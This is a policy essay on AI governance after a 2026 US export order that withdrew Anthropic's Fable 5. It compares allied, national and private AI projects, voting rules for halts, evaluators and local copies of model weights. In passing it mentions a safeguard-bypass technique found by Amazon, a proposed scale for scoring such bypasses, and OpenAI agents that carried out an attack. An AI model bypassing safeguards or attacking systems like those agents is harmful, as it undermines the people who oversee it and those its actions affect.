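Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The Commerce Department didn't have to publish a draft, hear objections or persuade a judge before it acted, which made export control both quicker and less accountable.

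### Belfield's ranking of private, national and allied projects

In the June order, one government acted through one firm. Belfield compared whole programmes in 2024 by ranking three ways of building advanced AI on seven properties, with 1 as the best rank. The three are a private project by a large technology company, a national project belonging to a single government, and an allied project, which is a US-led partnership with allies and companies.

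| Property | Private | National | Allied | Belfield's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 | Several elected governments would answer for choices that affect everyone |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 | States vet staff and guard sites more strictly than firms do |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | A clear lead and several decision-makers leave more time for testing |
| Non-adversarial | 2 | 3 | 1 | Other states would race against a single country's project |
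| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allies would be hard to recruit for a secret surprise attack |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 | One government could turn its project against its own democracy |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 | Private projects already exist |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 10 | |

Belfield only ranks the projects, and adding up the ranks is a poor way to compare them. The total puts the allied project clearly first and the other two level.

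Feasibility shouldn't be added to the other ranks, because a project that never starts can't be safe, secure or peaceful. Leaving the feasibility row out gives totals of 15, 14 and 7, but this favours the allied project even more because it assumes that the project exists. If the allied project has a one-in-ten chance of starting, its other six ranks have only a one-in-ten chance of applying.

The sum also gives every row the same weight for no particular reason. If feasibility counted five times, the private project would win with the lowest total, 20, against 22 for the allied project and 24 for the national one. Some rows also overlap. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" both depend on how rival states react, so the allied project gets credit twice for reassuring them. Ranks also don't show how far apart the projects are, and the gap between first and second may be tiny in one row and large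 in the next.

These are also one author's judgements. Belfield says his field has no consensus and he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The least secure judgement is his first-place ranking for legitimacy. It depends on several accountable governments taking part, yet he expects the United States to make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. He thinks the allies' ability to complain or leave would still restrain Washington. When the same allies complained in June 2026, they received a promise of progress, while the first exemptions went to American organisations.

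Belfield's list also omits speed and whether members could count on access. His allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties, but such a project could still be useless to a member that Washington had excluded.

### Why the properties conflict

More vetoes make a programme harder to misuse and slower to do anything at all. Suppose that nine governments run a project and a danger appears that justifies a halt. Each government takes a week on average to agree, and their decision times vary randomly and independently (in mathematical terms, they follow an exponential distribution). The average wait until *k* of the nine have agreed is then

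7 × [1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/(10 − *k*)] days

Suppose too that in any year each government has a 5 per cent chance of demanding a halt over a false alarm. The voting rule then makes a great deal of difference:

| Votes needed to halt | Average wait | Chance of a needless halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.8 days | 37% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.7 days | At most 7% |
| 5 of 9 | 5.2 days | Under 0.01% |
| 6 of 9 | 7.0 days | Under 0.01% |
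| 9 of 9 | 19.8 days | Under 0.01% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to stop the project takes 25 times as long as letting any one member stop it. But if one member could stop it alone, it would be stopped needlessly about once every three years, which is bad for anyone who relies on it. Requiring two votes prevents most of these needless stops and adds less than a day. The inputs are invented and real governments influence one another, so the exact figures don't matter. The pattern holds more widely, though, because the last few votes cause most of the delay and a second vote is enough to catch most individual mistakes.

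The same arithmetic supports a high threshold for releasing a model, because a delay usually costs money, while a mistaken release may be irreversible. A single rule would therefore be wrong for one of the two decisions.

Secrecy keeps spies from copying a model, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes. Belfield cites the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when Americans feared Soviet advantages that did not exist, partly because secrecy meant that few people could check the evidence. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that in June 2026 nearly 80 security experts asked the government to lift its export controls, arguing that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The experts might have been wrong about the risk, but the Commerce Department had published no evidence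 that they were.

Strict security can also slow a programme. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in small windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and need permission to travel to foreign conferences. Companies that adopted such rules would find it harder to hire and keep researchers, and their research would slow down. No company wants to adopt the rules before its competitors do, so he expects companies to adopt them only if governments require all of them to.

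Commercial pressure, too, can both speed up a fix and delay a withdrawal. Anthropic had a strong reason to get Fable 5 back on sale, and it had a new classifier ready in little more than two weeks. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards. But a company that loses money every day a model is unavailable will also be slow to withdraw it over a doubtful warning. If Sacks's account is right, that is what happened when Anthropic declined to act before the order. A state laboratory with no customers would have found it easier to withdraw the model, but would have had less reason to restore it quickly.

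Governments may be tempted to use export controls against companies they are in dispute with. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the export order came, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a power that can be used as political leverage over companies needs democratic as well as technical scrutiny. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington later also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, which makes pure revenge less likely. But the suspicion remains because, without published criteria, no one can show that the government treated the two companies alike.

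### Weighted votes and emergency powers

Under weighted voting, members that contribute more money get more votes. Belfield mentions the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where each country also has some basic votes. This system prevents small members from spending a large member's money and keeps the largest member interested. It can also give a large contributor a veto. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, and it can block the most important decisions alone because they need 85 per cent.

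Weighted votes make sense for an AI project's budget but work badly for emergencies, because the danger to a country doesn't depend on how much it has paid. A better arrangement would use weighted votes for budgets, let any two members order a short halt, and require a large majority to release a model. Belfield expects Washington to reject any system in which others could outvote it. It might accept a halt that ended after a few days unless a majority renewed it, since that would do little to slow the project.

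Emergency powers with later review apply the same idea to governments. A US federal judge can already issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but must explain why, and the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June. Commerce issued its partial exemptions that day, and it would also have had to justify keeping Fable 5 switched off. The rule would have saved only a few days of access but, more importantly, it would have made Commerce give its reasons to someone who could reject them.

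A time limit has weaknesses. Judges often defer to officials on national security, and officials could issue a new order on the fifteenth day. The review would also need technical advice from people independent of both the government and the company.

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards and procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes the improvised use of export law to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law.

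Commerce has since shown that it can publish an urgent rule about remote access. On 15 November 2026 it released one on the use of advanced chips and servers in third countries, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule covers hardware, not models. It took effect as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act first and consider comments afterwards. Companies can at least read it and see whether it applies to them.

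### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators could give governments and firms the same facts, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them. But evaluation alone would not have prevented the June shutdown, because American and British officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch and the two sides still had no agreed way to judge what Amazon's discovery meant.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points:

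1. How much ability it gives an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily others could find it.

If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first point, because other models could do the same things. An evaluator with access to those models could probably have checked that within a day or two, fast enough to inform an emergency order. The weakness is that the companies being judged are writing the scale. They may well be the best people to design it, but a body that sells no models should assign the scores. Governments would also have to say in advance which scores justify which response.

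Evaluators need secure access of their own. If reports about the AI Security Institute are correct, the June order removed an independent tester when its opinion was most useful. Foreign evaluators should have a standing exemption, because an order that shuts them out also prevents them from gathering evidence that could justify lifting it. They also need permission to publish their findings, or at least to warn a regulator. Otherwise a laboratory can take credit for inviting them without anyone else learning what they found.

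### Guaranteed access

A guarantee of access would improve reliability for foreign users if the supplier's government kept it, but a new administration can unilaterally cancel any guarantee its predecessor made alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule four months later, before its main obligations took effect.

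Even if Washington had exempted every British and French citizen from the June order on the first day, Anthropic couldn't have told them apart from other users. The exemptions of 26 June worked because they named particular organisations. Under a useful guarantee, hospitals, power companies and security agencies would therefore be listed in advance, have their identities checked and be given separate accounts that stay on when others are cut off. That would protect essential services but not ordinary businesses.

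Washington has begun to give selected organisations access to its most advanced models, but the selection process is opaque. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places in the "trusted partner" programme and confusion about how it works. A country can't plan on having access if it doesn't know how to get on the list or what would get it removed.

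Chips are easier to guarantee than models, because the buyer keeps them. In November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Every $10 billion would buy about 96,000 chips at Bernstein's October price for a Vera Rubin rack. That would be enough to run about 1,300 copies of Kimi K3, but Qatar would still depend on others for models.

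A guarantee is most believable when breaking it hurts the supplier. CEPA argues that the June order pushed European and Asian customers towards Chinese open-weight models and will make it difficult to present the United States as a reliable supplier again. That damage gives Washington a reason for restraint, but it was just as foreseeable on 12 June and didn't prevent the order.

### Locally held weights

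A copy of the weights on a country's own machines gives the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off. Belfield suggests that an allied project could train a model centrally and send the weights securely to licensed organisations in each member country, much as an enrichment plant sends nuclear fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous purposes.

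Rozenshtein considers the weights of frontier models the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself, and remote access a doubtful case. The US government could easily block the delivery of a copy of the weights. Once a copy had arrived, the government could only demand it back, unless the chips needed a regular signal from the United States to keep running. A copy that needed such a signal would give little more protection against a US cutoff than an online account.

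Local copies also make it harder to respond to newly discovered dangers. When Anthropic trained its new classifier in June, it could apply the classifier to every Fable 5 user at once because they all went through its own systems. If there had been copies in thirty countries, Anthropic would have had to ask each operator to install the update, and some would have done so late or never. Local copies protect countries from a foreign government withdrawing a model, but they also leave the developer unable to withdraw one that proves dangerous.

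This conflict is weaker for older models. A model a year behind the frontier is less dangerous if widely held, its flaws are better known, and it is good enough for most public services. Developers could deposit such models with allied governments, which would run them only after their access was cut off. The newest models would stay online, where their developers could fix them quickly.

### The four kinds of builder compared

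None of these designs changes who has the final say over the most advanced models, which remains with the firms and their home governments. Within that limit, a government choosing a supplier or a partner can at least compare their records:

| Builder | Responsiveness | Reliability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | *High for technical problems once they notice them.* Anthropic had a new classifier within about two weeks. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' attack, but paused its most capable models within five days of a later incident. | *High for delivery, low for foreign access.* The leading firms release better models every few months. Anthropic had to withdraw two models worldwide within hours of an order. | *Low.* Seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's votes. No outside inquiry into the 2026 incidents had stopped a training run by the autumn.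 |
| United States and China | *High for stopping things, low for building or legislating.* Commerce acted within a day of a complaint, and Beijing halted Ant Group's share sale two days before trading. Neither government trains a frontier model itself. | *Better for the owner than for others.* American agencies reportedly kept Anthropic's best models while allies had none. Washington has reversed its chip rules several times. | *Moderate for Americans, very low for foreigners and Chinese citizens.* Congress, courts and voters can check a president, but the June letter became public only through a leak. |
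| Other single states | *Mixed.* South Korea dropped two of five teams from its model contest within five months. Britain's next large public supercomputer is due in 2030. | *High for running modest models, none at the frontier.* Nobody abroad can switch off Taiwan's TAIDE. British start-ups asked for 17 months' worth of the country's best public AI machine. | *High over their own programmes in democracies, low over imported models.* Parliaments can question ministers, but almost none of the testing bodies in twenty countries and regions can act on its results. |
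| International bodies and coalitions | *Low.* ITER's members argued for about 18 months over a site. The EU has extended the deadlines for its gigafactory bids. | *Often late, then durable for members in good standing.* Galileo works, but the EU excluded Britain from its secure service, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme. | *High between governments where votes are equal, indirect for citizens.* CERN gives each member one vote. Under Forethought's plan for an AGI project, the United States could decide alone whether to train. |
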